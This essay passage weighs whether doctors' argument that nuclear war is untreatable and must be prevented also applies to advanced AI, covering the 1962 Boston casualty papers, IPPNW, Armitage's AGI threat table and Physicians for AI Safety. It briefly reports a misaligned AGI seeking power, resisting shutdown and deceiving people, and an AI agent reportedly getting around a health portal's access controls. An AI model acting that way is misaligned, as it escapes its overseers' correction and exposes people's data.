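# Does the medical argument against nuclear war apply to advanced AI?

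## What did doctors argue about nuclear war?

Since the early 1960s, doctors have argued that no health system could treat the victims of a nuclear war, and that the medical profession must therefore help prevent one. Some doctors now make the same argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether they are right depends partly on what doctors originally claimed about nuclear war and how well the evidence supported it.

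The medical argument holds that people must prevent a catastrophe if it lies beyond treatment, meaning that medical care could avert only a negligible part of the harm, either because the harm is so large or because it wrecks the means of care. With AI, two dangers matter. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for instance to help them make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it.

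Public health workers divide prevention into three levels. Primary prevention stops a harm from occurring, as the measles vaccine does. Secondary prevention catches a harm early, as when a screening test finds bowel cancer before the patient has symptoms. Tertiary prevention limits the damage from a harm that has already occurred, as when physiotherapy helps someone walk again after a stroke. Medicine normally works at all three levels, but the doctors who studied nuclear war concluded that only primary prevention was available to them.

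### The Boston calculation

In March 1961 Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, went to a private house in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to hear the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker. Alexander (2013) recalls in *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility* that within days a small group of colleagues was meeting in Lown's living room. They named themselves Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR). They found almost nothing in the medical literature about what a hydrogen bomb, roughly a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would do to a crowded city, so they wrote the papers themselves.

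The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed the papers on 31 May 1962. Its editor, Joseph Garland, had at first turned them down as political rather than medical, then read them over a weekend and changed his mind. Lown (2008) gives this account in *The Final Epidemic*, the opening chapter of a memoir.

Accounts of the imagined attack differ. *Chain Reactions* (Miller, 2018) describes a 20-megaton bomb on Boston and an 8-megaton bomb on an air base about 20 miles away, which together kill about two million people at once and injure another million. Lown remembers ten weapons on Massachusetts, totaling 56 megatons. In that version, a million of Greater Boston's 2,875,000 people die instantly, a million more are fatally injured, and 500,000 have injuries they would probably survive.

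One of the papers, by Victor Sidel, Jack Geiger and Lown, asked what a doctor could do afterwards. The central calculation is short:

1. Boston had 6,500 doctors. About 10 per cent of them would be alive, unhurt and able to work, which leaves 650.
2. Each of the 650 would face about 1,700 acutely injured people.
3. At ten minutes a patient, 1,700 patients take 17,000 minutes, or about 283 hours.
4. A doctor who worked 20 hours a day would need just over 14 days to see each of them once.

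Lown's answer is 8 to 14 days. Eight days corresponds to about 960 patients per doctor, so the shorter figure presumably assumes fewer injured or more doctors. The ratio of 1,700 patients per doctor also doesn't exactly match either set of casualty totals, since it implies about 1.1 million injured. Miller's total of one million would give each doctor about 1,540 patients and take 13 days, while Lown's 1.5 million would give each about 2,300 and take 19 days. Errors of this size don't undermine the argument, because a person with a severed artery or deep burns cannot wait even a week.

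Severe burns are more likely to kill when treatment is delayed. *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World* (Abrams, 1986) cites a study in which 63 per cent of patients who reached hospital two hours after the burn died, compared with 88 per cent of those whose treatment began between 6 and 23 hours after it. The Boston doctors assumed that each ten-minute consultation would be done without X-rays, laboratory tests, drugs, blood, oxygen or beds. Most of the fatally injured would die without seeing a doctor, even for pain relief.

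Sidel, Geiger and Lown also asked whether scarce painkillers should go to the dying or to people who might recover, and what a doctor should say to the many patients who would ask for euthanasia. In the passages that Miller quotes, they called the Hippocratic Oath and its modern successors "curiously and sadly obsolete" in such conditions. They ended by calling on doctors to take up a new branch of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war.

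### Why care would fail

In the Boston calculation, the attack creates too many patients and destroys most of the health system that would treat them. If all 6,500 doctors had escaped unhurt, each would have about 170 patients instead of 1,700 and could see them all once in roughly a day and a half. The loss of doctors lengthens that to a fortnight.

Treating a patient takes much more than a ten-minute visit, though, and one bomb could injure too many people for even fully staffed and supplied hospitals to treat quickly. *Nuclear bomb and public health* describes a US government scenario in which a bomb explodes over Detroit and no other city is attacked. The bomb kills 470,000 people and injures 630,000, about 409,000 of them with burns. In the 1980s the whole United States had 1,346 beds in specialist burn units.

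The evidence for the other half of the argument comes from Hiroshima. The bomb killed or injured about nine in ten of the city's doctors and nurses (270 of 298 doctors and 1,564 of 1,780 nurses), according to the Peace and Health Blog (2008). The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined Hiroshima after the war, found only three of the city's 45 civilian hospitals usable. Marcel Junod, a Red Cross doctor who arrived a month after the explosion, described a handful of surviving health workers who could not care for the huge number of wounded. Hiroshima could hope for help from the rest of Japan, but Lown and colleagues assumed that Boston would get no help from the rest of America, which would be under attack too.

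Medical losses would be so high because doctors and hospitals cluster in cities. When Abrams wrote, 73 per cent of Americans lived in urban areas but 87 per cent of doctors did, so an attack on cities would kill or injure a larger share of doctors than of the population. Abrams started from federal estimates that a massive attack on the United States would leave 93 million survivors, 32 million of them injured. He estimated that about 48,000 of the country's 371,000 active doctors could still work. Some 17.6 million people would need a hospital bed and 273,000 beds would remain, or one for every 64 patients. Every burn bed would probably be gone. Fallout would keep rescuers out of the areas where most of the injured lay, and radiation would have fogged much of the X-ray film that surgeons needed to find fractures and wounds.

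The Massachusetts Department of Public Health reached a similar result on a smaller scale in *A Public Health Concern*, a November 1983 brochure that extended the 1962 figures to 20-megaton attacks on Boston, Worcester and Springfield. The attacks would kill about 80 per cent of the state's doctors, destroy 81 of its 127 acute-care hospitals and injure more than two million people. The table below applies the Boston assumptions, that each doctor spends ten minutes on a patient and works 20 hours a day, to all three sets of figures.

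| Scenario | Injured | Doctors left | Injured per doctor | Days to see each once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1962 (Lown) | about 1.1 million (implied) | 650 | 1,700 | 14 |
| Three Massachusetts cities, 1983 (Massachusetts Department of Public Health) | 2.2 million | about 2,400 | about 930 | 8 |
| United States, 1986 (Abrams) | 32 million | about 48,000 | 663 | 5.5 |

The ratio of doctors to patients looks better over a wider area because it includes doctors from places the bombs missed. But those doctors could not reach most of the patients, so the national average understates the shortage in any one bombed city.

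These studies came mostly from campaigners against nuclear weapons, who chose large attacks. But researchers who favour preparation have found the same two problems. In *Vulnerability of populations and the urban health care systems*, Bell and Dallas (2007) modelled explosions of 20 and 550 kilotons in New York, Chicago, Washington and Atlanta. They concluded that the casualties alone would overwhelm medical care, and that the hospitals and supplies needed to respond were at serious risk.

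### How the argument spread

PSR took its findings to hospital lectures and public meetings. Alexander calls its message a "medical model", in which prevention was the only intervention that worked because nuclear war had no treatment. The organisation faded in the late 1960s, as its members turned their attention to the Vietnam War, and revived from 1978 under the paediatrician Helen Caldicott. In 1980 Lown, the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov and several others founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), so that doctors from both sides of the Cold War could make the case together. Seventy-three doctors attended its first congress, near Washington, in March 1981. Within five years IPPNW had 145,000 members in forty countries, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

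By then, the argument had spread beyond campaigners. The World Health Organization (WHO) published studies of nuclear war and health services during the 1980s, and the 1987 edition stated its conclusion in public health terms. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Forrow, Blair and colleagues, 1998) quotes that edition's finding that the only way to treat the health effects was "primary prevention, that is, the prevention of nuclear war". Read strictly, this rules out the other two levels of prevention, because once the missiles have landed, catching the harm early and limiting it afterwards would achieve too little to count as treatment.

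After the Cold War, doctors reached the same conclusion from new scenarios. Forrow and colleagues imagined a single Russian submarine launching its missiles by accident, with 48 warheads of 100 kilotons each reaching eight American urban areas. A firestorm would kill nearly everyone within 4.3 kilometres of each explosion, and from census data they estimated 6,838,000 immediate deaths. Most of each city's major medical centres were also within that distance. For comparison, they pointed to the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, which killed 6,500 people and injured 34,900. Outside medical help took a long time to arrive even there, with no radiation and the rest of the country unharmed. *Projected US Casualties and Destruction of US Medical Services* (Helfand, Forrow and colleagues, 2002) later took the same approach to Russian attacks with 500 and 2,000 warheads.

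The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose job is to help the victims of war, told the United Nations in 2012 that the world had no adequate international capacity to assist the victims if anyone detonated a nuclear weapon. Unlike the WHO's conclusion, this claim applies even to a single weapon. It is also weaker, because it calls the available help inadequate rather than useless.

Campaigners tend not to separate the two claims. When the American Public Health Association issued a statement on nuclear weapons in 2020, its first author, the psychiatrist Tova Fuller, said that as a medical infrastructure "we can't prepare for a nuclear attack". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Weapons as a Public Health Issue* (2020) uses similar wording. In October 2025, 324 health professionals, students and activists met at IPPNW's congress in Nagasaki with much the same message, which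 Common Dreams' *From Nagasaki, a Prescription for Survival* (2025) puts as "We must prevent what we cannot cure".

### One bomb or many

Medical care could save some lives after a single nuclear explosion, contrary to the claim that medicine can do nothing. *Justification for a Nuclear Global Health Workforce* describes the effects of a 20-kiloton explosion in Washington by distance from the centre. Within 750 metres, almost nobody survives. Between 750 and 1,250 metres, about half the people die at once, and most of the others receive a fatal dose of radiation. Further out, the blast is weaker and burns are less severe. Beyond the central area, radiation casualties occur within a plume that covers only a small part of the city. A great many people in and around Washington would therefore still be alive, and some would live or die depending on the care they received.

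Shelter could keep many of them from becoming patients. According to Abrams, the intensity of fallout drops to a tenth after seven hours and to a hundredth after about two days. Someone who spends the first day in a basement or deep inside a large building therefore avoids most of the dose they would have received in the street. For this reason, US federal planning guidance, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency reissued in a third edition in 2022, tells people to get indoors quickly and stay there.

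Triage, the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need care and how much they would gain from it, could save more people. Jennifer Leaning, in the Institute of Medicine's *Burn and Blast Casualties* (1986), gives the example of a hospital with ten units of blood left. Staff could give all ten to one critically wounded patient, who might die anyway, or two each to five patients who would then recover. Under triage, they would treat the five. After a nuclear explosion, the choices would be far harsher than in any disaster American hospitals have known. *Health Care System Planning for and Response to a Nuclear Detonation* projects more than 1,000 casualties for each available operating room at some hospitals, and advises staff to focus on the patients they can save instead of trying to do their usual work faster. People with radiation sickness may look well at first. The National Academies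 recommend that responders identify those who could survive with intensive supportive care and send them to hospitals that can provide it. After a 10-kiloton explosion at ground level, good triage and treatment could save many thousands of seriously injured people.

Some doctors argued from the start that their usefulness after a nuclear attack would depend on how well they and the emergency services had prepared. *The American Community Looks at Civil Defense* made this argument in New York's state medical journal in the early 1960s.

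Doctors in the PSR tradition reply that their argument concerns nuclear war, not a single bomb, and that such a war may not stop at one explosion. *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023), an editorial by editors of medical journals around the world, warns that any nuclear detonation could rapidly escalate to all-out war. Forrow and colleagues make a similar point about their submarine scenario, because the United States might retaliate against a launch that Russia never intended.

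*Human Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Detonations in New Delhi (India)* compares the effects of one 25-kiloton bomb on the city with those of six. With six bombs, the number of people who need only minimal care stays about the same, but far more need immediate care, about 2.7 million, and triage officers would leave far more to die. A single one-megaton bomb would leave about 4.9 million in need of immediate care.

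Using more weapons also removes the outside help that plans for a single bomb rely on. After one explosion, hospitals up to 200 miles away can expect casualties to arrive by car, because people can drive that far on a tank of petrol. Ambulances, blood and surgeons can be sent to the bombed city. If the neighbouring cities are burning too, they can't treat its injured or send help.

The reply succeeds for a war between nuclear-armed states. It is weaker for a terrorist bomb, because no further explosions need follow the first. In that case, the older claim that care would be futile should give way to the Red Cross's more modest claim that care would be inadequate. The reply also depends on a forecast of what leaders and commanders would do once deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to prevent any attack, had failed. Medical evidence can establish what happens to the patients of one bomb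 or of fifty, but not whether the first bomb would lead to the others, which depends on politics and military command.

### What a larger war would do

Abbasi and colleagues give the casualty estimates that the campaign now uses. A war with 250 of the world's roughly 13,000 nuclear weapons could kill 120 million people outright and put two billion at risk of famine. A large war between the United States and Russia could kill 200 million or more in the near term, and then perhaps five to six billion through a "nuclear winter".

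Most of those later deaths would come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, lowering temperatures and ruining harvests across the world. Many of the victims would live in countries that no bomb had hit, where hospitals and doctors were unharmed. Care would still fail there because doctors cannot treat starvation without food, a problem the Boston papers did not cover.

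The famine estimates are less certain than the estimates of immediate deaths. Immediate deaths are estimated from where people live and the physics of blast and fire, which is fairly well known from weapons tests and two bombed cities. The famine estimates also depend on how much soot the fires would produce, how high it would rise, what the cold would do to crops, and how governments and traders would share the remaining food. Lee, Kellis and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?*, write that a war between the United States and Russia would threaten five billion people with famine, while Abbasi and colleagues, citing the same 2022 modelling study, write that it could kill five to six billion. Lee and colleagues also concede that human extinction is debatable, and advise doctors to lead with the health effects, which are serious enough without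 it.

Much of the official health evidence is decades old, and two international bodies have set out to update it. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. In May 2025 the WHO's member states asked the organisation to update its studies from the 1980s.

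## Who has applied the argument to AI, and what do they claim?

Doctors have compared advanced AI to nuclear war in medical journals since at least 2023, and in September 2026 a new group began asking them to sign a joint statement about it. Nearly all of these doctors claim that AI could be catastrophic for health. The Boston doctors made a stronger claim about nuclear war, that no health system could treat the victims. The difference matters because medicine can still save many people in a catastrophe, as vaccines and hospitals could in an influenza pandemic that killed tens of millions. Concluding that only primary prevention will work, as the WHO did about nuclear war, requires the stronger claim, and the doctors who write about AI have hardly argued for it.

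### The argument moves to climate change

Doctors had extended the argument to other threats before they applied it to AI. In *Existential Health Care Ethics*, an editorial for a journal issue on medicine and human extinction, Kellis (2025) recalls a 1991 proposal that IPPNW should take on anything that compromised "global security". The American Academy of Family Physicians recounts in *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race* that PSR later added military spending, fossil fuels and climate change to its list of the gravest threats to health. On its web page *We Must Prevent What We Cannot Cure*, PSR now uses that slogan for both its nuclear and climate programmes.

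Schwartz, Parker and colleagues (2006), in *Global Environmental Change*, explained the comparison at greater length. They recounted the history of the Boston papers and IPPNW, then wrote that climate change could be seen as nuclear war "in slow motion". They had to change much of the original argument to make the comparison fit.

Climate change was already killing people, whereas nuclear war was a possibility. Schwartz and colleagues cited an estimate of at least 150,000 deaths a year, and 35,000 deaths in Europe's 2003 heatwave. A few governments control nuclear weapons, but billions of people add to climate change by driving, heating their homes and eating. So Schwartz and colleagues wanted doctors to advise patients on how they live, much as doctors already advise smokers to quit. They also wanted products labelled with their carbon emissions, and government policies that would make sustainable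 choices cheaper.

The most important change concerned treatment. Schwartz and colleagues accepted that people would probably have to adapt to some warming, because the climate would keep heating up even if all emissions stopped immediately. They added that no amount of adaptation would protect people adequately without large cuts in emissions. But adaptation is still useful, since nurses can cool and rehydrate a patient with heatstroke, and a town can move people out before a flood. The climate version of the argument therefore still favours prevention but leaves room for preparation. Schwartz and colleagues also objected to relying on adaptation on moral grounds, because rich people could buy protection for themselves and carry on polluting.

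### Warnings in medical journals

IPPNW leaders helped bring AI into the argument. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was a warning published in *BMJ Global Health*. Its five authors included Ruth Mitchell, a neurosurgeon who chaired IPPNW's board, and Carlos Umaña, IPPNW's co-president.

They described three sets of threats, which the journal's publisher summarised in a press release, BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* (2023):

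- Governments and other powerful groups could use AI to manipulate and watch people. The authors said AI had already helped to subvert elections in Kenya, the United States and France, and that at least 75 countries besides China were expanding AI surveillance.
- Armies could use lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack people without human supervision. Manufacturers could produce them cheaply in large numbers and fit them to drones.
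- AI could take over tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade, and unemployment is strongly associated with worse health.

These harms could be very large, but most of them can be treated or eased after they happen. Governments can pay benefits to people who lose their jobs, and doctors can treat the depression and heavy drinking that sometimes follow. Federspiel and colleagues asked for policies that would break the link between unemployment and ill health, which would be tertiary prevention. Surgeons can operate on people wounded by drones. A large enough drone attack might overwhelm them, but showing that would require comparing the number of wounded with the number of surgeons, as the Boston doctors did.

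Federspiel and colleagues treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) separately, defining it as a machine that could learn and perform the full range of tasks that humans can. If it could also improve itself, they argued, it might become far more intelligent and powerful than people, and might harm or subjugate them, deliberately or not. Of the dangers they discuss, this one is the most likely to cause harm that medicine couldn't treat. However, in the paper's abstract they based their advice on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. A doctor can accept that principle without believing that treatment would fail.

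They asked for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI and a ban on certain types and uses of AI. The press release's headline was broader, announcing a call to halt AI research and development until governments had regulated it.

Federspiel and colleagues compare AI with nuclear war in a passage quoted by Becker's Hospital Review in *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ*. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize, they wrote, because it put together authoritative, evidence-based arguments about nuclear war, and "We must do the same with AI". The passage uses IPPNW as an example of a successful campaign by doctors. It is a separate question whether AI shares the feature of nuclear war that made IPPNW's case so strong, the collapse of medical care.

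Some writers share the same fear but reach conclusions further from the medical argument. In *Global health in the age of AI*, Faerron Guzmán (2024) cited the existential risks of AI as a reason for health workers to help develop and govern it, so that poorer and more vulnerable people would share the benefits.

Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner who also teaches at the University of Nottingham, has made the fullest case so far. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) divides the threats from AGI into misuse and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human values. The table below is a condensed version of his.

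| Threat | Example | Effect on public health, according to Armitage |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyberattack | Someone alters patient records or interferes with monitoring equipment | Crippled health systems, unsafe care |
| Misuse: disinformation | Someone spreads false health information | Loss of trust, refusal of health measures |
| Misuse: weapons | AGI helps someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mass casualties, new engineered pathogens |
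| Misalignment: harmful goals | AGI pursues a good aim by terrible means | Forced sterilisation to protect maternal health, universal quarantine to control disease |
| Misalignment: loss of control | People can no longer control the AGI | AGI seeks power, resists shutdown and deceives people |
| Misalignment: existential risk | A superintelligent AGI behaves unpredictably | Human extinction |

Armitage's entry for loss of control is odd because the column for public health effects lists things the AGI might do, but no injuries or illnesses. It remains unclear how an AGI that resisted shutdown would hurt people, and how many of them doctors could then help.

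Armitage comes closest to the stronger claim when he writes that once misaligned AGIs had become autonomous enough, reversing their behaviour "would likely be unachievable". But he is describing control of the AGI rather than treatment of patients. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch either, but doctors could still save many people on the outskirts of a city hit by one missile. Armitage also raises the possibility of human extinction. In that case the stronger claim is true by definition, because no patients or doctors would be left, and medical evidence adds nothing to it. The Boston doctors, by contrast, had to work out what would happen to the survivors.

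Armitage's examples of misuse could support a better argument. The Boston calculation depended on one event that both injured people and destroyed the means of treating them. An engineered pathogen could make people ill, and a cyberattack could disable the hospitals that would treat them. If someone used AI to do both at the same time, the result might resemble the Boston scenario on a small scale. Armitage lists the two threats separately and doesn't estimate how many people would fall ill or how many hospitals would stop working.

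He does propose such research, by a coalition of health professionals that would study and publicise the effects of AI on health "with the same rigour that the IPPNW applied to atomic weapons". Its members would assess how automation affects mental health, how AGI could worsen biological threats, and how misinformation changes people's behaviour. They would also explain the work of AI safety researchers to politicians and the public in terms of illness and death. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial general intelligence*, a shorter article from four months earlier, had already named IPPNW as a precedent, but asked only that doctors influence how AGI is governed and developed.

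IPPNW started out with the Boston casualty figures already in hand. Armitage's coalition would have to begin campaigning before it had anything comparable.

### A statement for doctors to sign

A version of the coalition, Physicians for AI Safety, launched in September 2026 with three founders, including Armitage. Deaton's post on the political site Blog for Iowa, *Physicians For AI Safety* (2026), reprints a letter in which Armitage invites another doctor to sign the group's statement. The one-sentence statement calls for "preventing severe harm from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

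Armitage explains in the letter that the statement is short so that people can sign it "without endorsing any particular forecast or policy". It is meant to show that many doctors see advanced AI as a threat to public health, and to make it easier for others to say so. He adds that the group doesn't oppose all AI, and that many of its members use AI in their work. Physicians, residents and medical students from any country can sign. He doesn't say how many people have signed, but he names one signatory, Ira Helfand, who led the 2002 study of Russian nuclear attacks on the United States. He also mentions a recent incident in which, according to the Australian prime minister, an OpenAI agent got around the access controls on a government health data portal.

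The wording resembles a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, issued in May 2023. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others (Goudarzi, 2023). They asked for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The doctors replaced "mitigating" with "preventing" and "the risk of extinction" with "severe harm".

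"Preventing" is closer to the language of the nuclear campaign, but "severe harm" covers far more than extinction. A cyberattack that shut ten hospitals for a week would cause severe harm, and other hospitals could take many of the patients. A doctor can therefore sign without believing that AI could cause harm that medicine could not treat.

The change also makes the statement easier to defend. *AI and the falling sky*, a paper by researchers from several medical schools and other institutions, argues that talk of existential risk diverts attention from more immediate problems, such as who benefits from AI and who bears its risks. IPPNW wanted to protect vulnerable people alive today, but Kellis writes that some of those who now campaign against extinction want above all to secure a future in which "superior" descendants of humanity colonise space. Doctors who promise only to prevent severe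 harm don't have to share that aim, and they can count the immediate problems among those harms.

Neither statement explains what AI has in common with both pandemics and nuclear war, which call for different responses. Doctors prepare for pandemics at all three levels of prevention, but for nuclear war the medical argument leaves only the first. Lee and colleagues also group the two when they urge health professionals to treat nuclear war as an imminent threat, as they do pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. Such lists work well for showing that a danger is serious but are less useful for deciding what to do about it. Vaccines and spare hospital beds are worth paying for if AI resembles a pandemic, but the medical argument implies that they would achieve very little if it resembles nuclear war.

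### What the medical associations talk about

Deaton's post says that Physicians for AI Safety made its statement "with six prominent physician organizations". This looks like a mistake, because Armitage's letter mentions no such organisations, and six American medical bodies published a joint statement on a different subject at about the same time. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) lists them as the American Medical Association and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists and surgeons.

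The six physician groups' statement was about AI in patient care. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that it came a day after the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a conference that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The groups replied that such claims belittle doctors' expertise and could damage patients' trust. They welcomed AI as a source of new tools, and said that patient safety and medical expertise should guide its development. Littrell quotes nothing from the statement about pandemics, nuclear war or loss of control.

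The AMA's other work on AI has a similar focus. The AMA distinguishes AI tools that support care from the practice of medicine itself. It has asked for clear liability rules for clinical AI and for oversight of generative AI in medicine based on the risk of each use. It has also urged Congress to strengthen safeguards for chatbots, including limits on the data they collect and keep. Its members deal with these issues at work. Littrell cites an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 doctors in which 81 per cent said they used AI professionally, more than twice the share in 2023.

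The AMA does discuss threats to human survival. Its *Amid nuclear and climate threats, what duties do physicians have?* (2025) introduces members to the ethics of human extinction and reminds them of a declaration of professional duties that the association adopted in 2001. As the title suggests, the threats it covers are nuclear weapons and climate change. Kellis's editorial appeared in the AMA's ethics journal, which notes that its articles don't necessarily reflect AMA policy. Physicians for AI Safety therefore represents the doctors who sign its statement and has no visible backing from the profession's largest American bodies.

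### Keeping AI out of nuclear command

IPPNW's official position on AI is much narrower than the 2023 article by two of its leaders. The organization asks the nine nuclear-armed states not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings of an attack and give orders to launch. A working group that IPPNW set up at its Nagasaki congress in October 2025 coordinates the campaign. In July 2026, at a meeting of Nobel laureates in Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, IPPNW argued for a "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons. It also opposes building nuclear power stations to supply AI with electricity. Its list of demands doesn't include a moratorium on AGI.

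The demand about nuclear command uses the medical argument without any analogy, because the feared outcome is nuclear war and AI is only a possible cause. Everything that doctors have worked out since 1962 about burns, hospitals and surviving staff still applies, since a patient's injuries are the same whether a person or a machine ordered the launch. Forrow and colleagues have already studied the kind of event that IPPNW has in mind, an accidental launch from a submarine.

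IPPNW still has to show that AI would make a launch more likely, and it gives two reasons. First, machine learning could speed up warfare and leave leaders with less time to decide. Second, in several past false alarms, the established procedure called for a nuclear strike, but people used their judgement and held back. A machine built to follow the procedure would presumably have launched.

That history is a good reason to leave launch decisions to people. It is a weaker reason to ban AI from the whole command system, because a program that only checked radar data for faults might catch some false alarms sooner. IPPNW also attributes humanity's survival so far to luck, which suggests that human judgement is not a dependable safeguard either. IPPNW accepts this, and presents the ban as a step to take while it works to abolish nuclear weapons.

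## When does "prevent it, because we cannot treat it" follow?

The slogan "We must prevent what we cannot cure" goes straight from a medical fact to a decision about where people should put their money and effort. Doctors rarely spelled out the premises in between, because most readers would grant them for an all-out nuclear war. They are much less obvious for AI. Written out in full, the argument runs:

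1. The harm is beyond treatment: existing medical care would avert almost none of it.
2. Spending more on response would change this very little.
3. Prevention can lower the probability that the harm occurs.
4. Therefore effort should go to prevention.

Only premise 1 is purely medical. Doctors can count surgeons, burn beds and doses of vaccine, and compare them with the likely number of patients. Premise 2 is partly medical, because doctors know how many more lives extra blood or surgeons could save, but they have no special knowledge of what else the money could buy. Responding to a harm also involves much more than medicine. For example, a government with a year's grain in store can feed people whom doctors could not save from famine. So people outside medicine can still do a lot about a harm that doctors cannot treat.

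Premise 3 depends on diplomacy, military command and engineering rather than medicine, and the Boston calculation contained no information about how to stop a war. The conclusion adds the value judgement that people should spend money where it saves the most lives, and it assumes that prevention and response compete for the same money. Concluding that doctors in particular should campaign also requires a premise about professional duty. Kellis writes that IPPNW supplied one when it argued that physicians have duties to prevent global catastrophe.

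Premise 1 is easy to mistake for premise 2. In 1985, doctors could have said truthfully that care would save almost nobody with AIDS, so premise 1 was roughly true. But premise 2 was false, because research later produced drugs that let people live with HIV for decades.

### What extra spending buys

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together:

expected loss = p × L × (1 − r)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe in a given year, L is the number of people who would die if nobody responded, and r is the share of those deaths that a response would avert. Premise 1 means that r is close to zero, premise 2 means that money would hardly raise r, and premise 3 means that money could lower p.

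Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance each year and would kill 100 million people. With no useful response, the expected loss is a million lives a year. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change | p | r | Expected deaths a year | Expected lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 | 1,000,000 | – |
| Prevention cuts p by a tenth | 0.9% | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
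| Response averts 1% of deaths | 1% | 0.01 | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Response averts 10% of deaths | 1% | 0.1 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Response averts 30% of deaths | 1% | 0.3 | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| Prevention cuts p by a tenth and response averts 30% of deaths | 0.9% | 0.3 | 630,000 | 370,000 |

Prevention saves ten times as many lives as a response that averts 1 per cent of the deaths, but only a third as many as a response that averts 30 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people instead of 100 million, each option in the table would save ten times as many lives, and their order would stay the same. The size of the harm therefore doesn't settle whether prevention or response is the better use of money.

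The size of a catastrophe does matter when it affects r, as it did in the Boston calculation. But anyone making the argument has to show that effect for each kind of catastrophe, because 100 million people who need a vaccine are much easier to help than 100 million who need a surgeon.

The 1 per cent is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure for a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) notes that President Kennedy is said to have once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the US government on nuclear strategy, reportedly thought such a war was certain. People can compare prevention with response without agreeing on p, because cutting p by a tenth reduces expected deaths by a tenth whether p is 1 per cent or 30 per cent. They do need an estimate of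 p to decide how much to spend on prevention and response together, compared with malaria or cancer.

Prevention saves fewer lives when response already works fairly well, because some of the people it protects would have survived anyway. This is why the last row of the table shows 370,000 lives saved rather than 400,000. In general, cutting p by a fraction x saves more lives than raising r by an amount d when x × (1 − r) is greater than d.

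Costs can reverse the ranking. Suppose cutting p by a tenth costs $10 billion a year, and the response that averts 1 per cent of deaths costs $500 million. Prevention then saves 10,000 expected lives per billion dollars and response saves 20,000. Response is the better buy even though it averts only a "negligible" share of the harm, which would be a million deaths if the catastrophe came. Premise 2 therefore has to mean that extra response would achieve little for its cost, not just that response could never avert much of the harm.

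### Two ways to reduce a loss

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished spending that makes a loss less likely, which they called "self-protection", from spending that makes it smaller, which they called "self-insurance". Replacing a house's old wiring is self-protection against fire, and installing sprinklers is self-insurance. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) applied the same terms to what countries do for their security.

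Economists use "prevention" for both kinds of spending, as Courbage, Rey and Treich explain in *Prevention and precaution*. In public health terms, self-protection is primary prevention, and self-insurance covers most of what doctors do after harm occurs. Some policies do both. If nuclear-armed states cut their arsenals from thousands of weapons to a few dozen, the worst possible war would be smaller, even if war remained just as likely.

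Ehrlich and Becker also considered ordinary insurance, which pays money after a loss. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) extended the theory to things that money can't replace, such as good health or a child's life. They showed that even a cautious person offered a fair price will usually not insure such things in full, because the payout doesn't restore what was lost. When lives are at stake, compensation therefore can't substitute for lowering p or raising r.

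Cook and Graham repeat an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser that seems to favour spending heavily on prevention. A community without fire insurance may sensibly pay $12,000 a year for a fire engine that prevents one $10,000 fire a year, because each household pays only a little extra to avoid the risk of losing everything. Nobody can insure the whole world against a global catastrophe either, so people might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to reduce the danger.

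But that kind of caution is no reason to choose prevention over response. A better response makes the worst outcome less bad, while cutting its probability from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent does not. Ehrlich and Becker suspected that the incentive to buy self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, might be as strong for people who like risk as for people who avoid it. Someone who fears the worst case above all has a good reason to pay for response, if response works.

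### Defence in depth

Some researchers who study human extinction disagree with the idea of concentrating on prevention. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who can never recover. Extinction happens only if all three fail, so its probability is a product:

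probability of extinction = c × g × e

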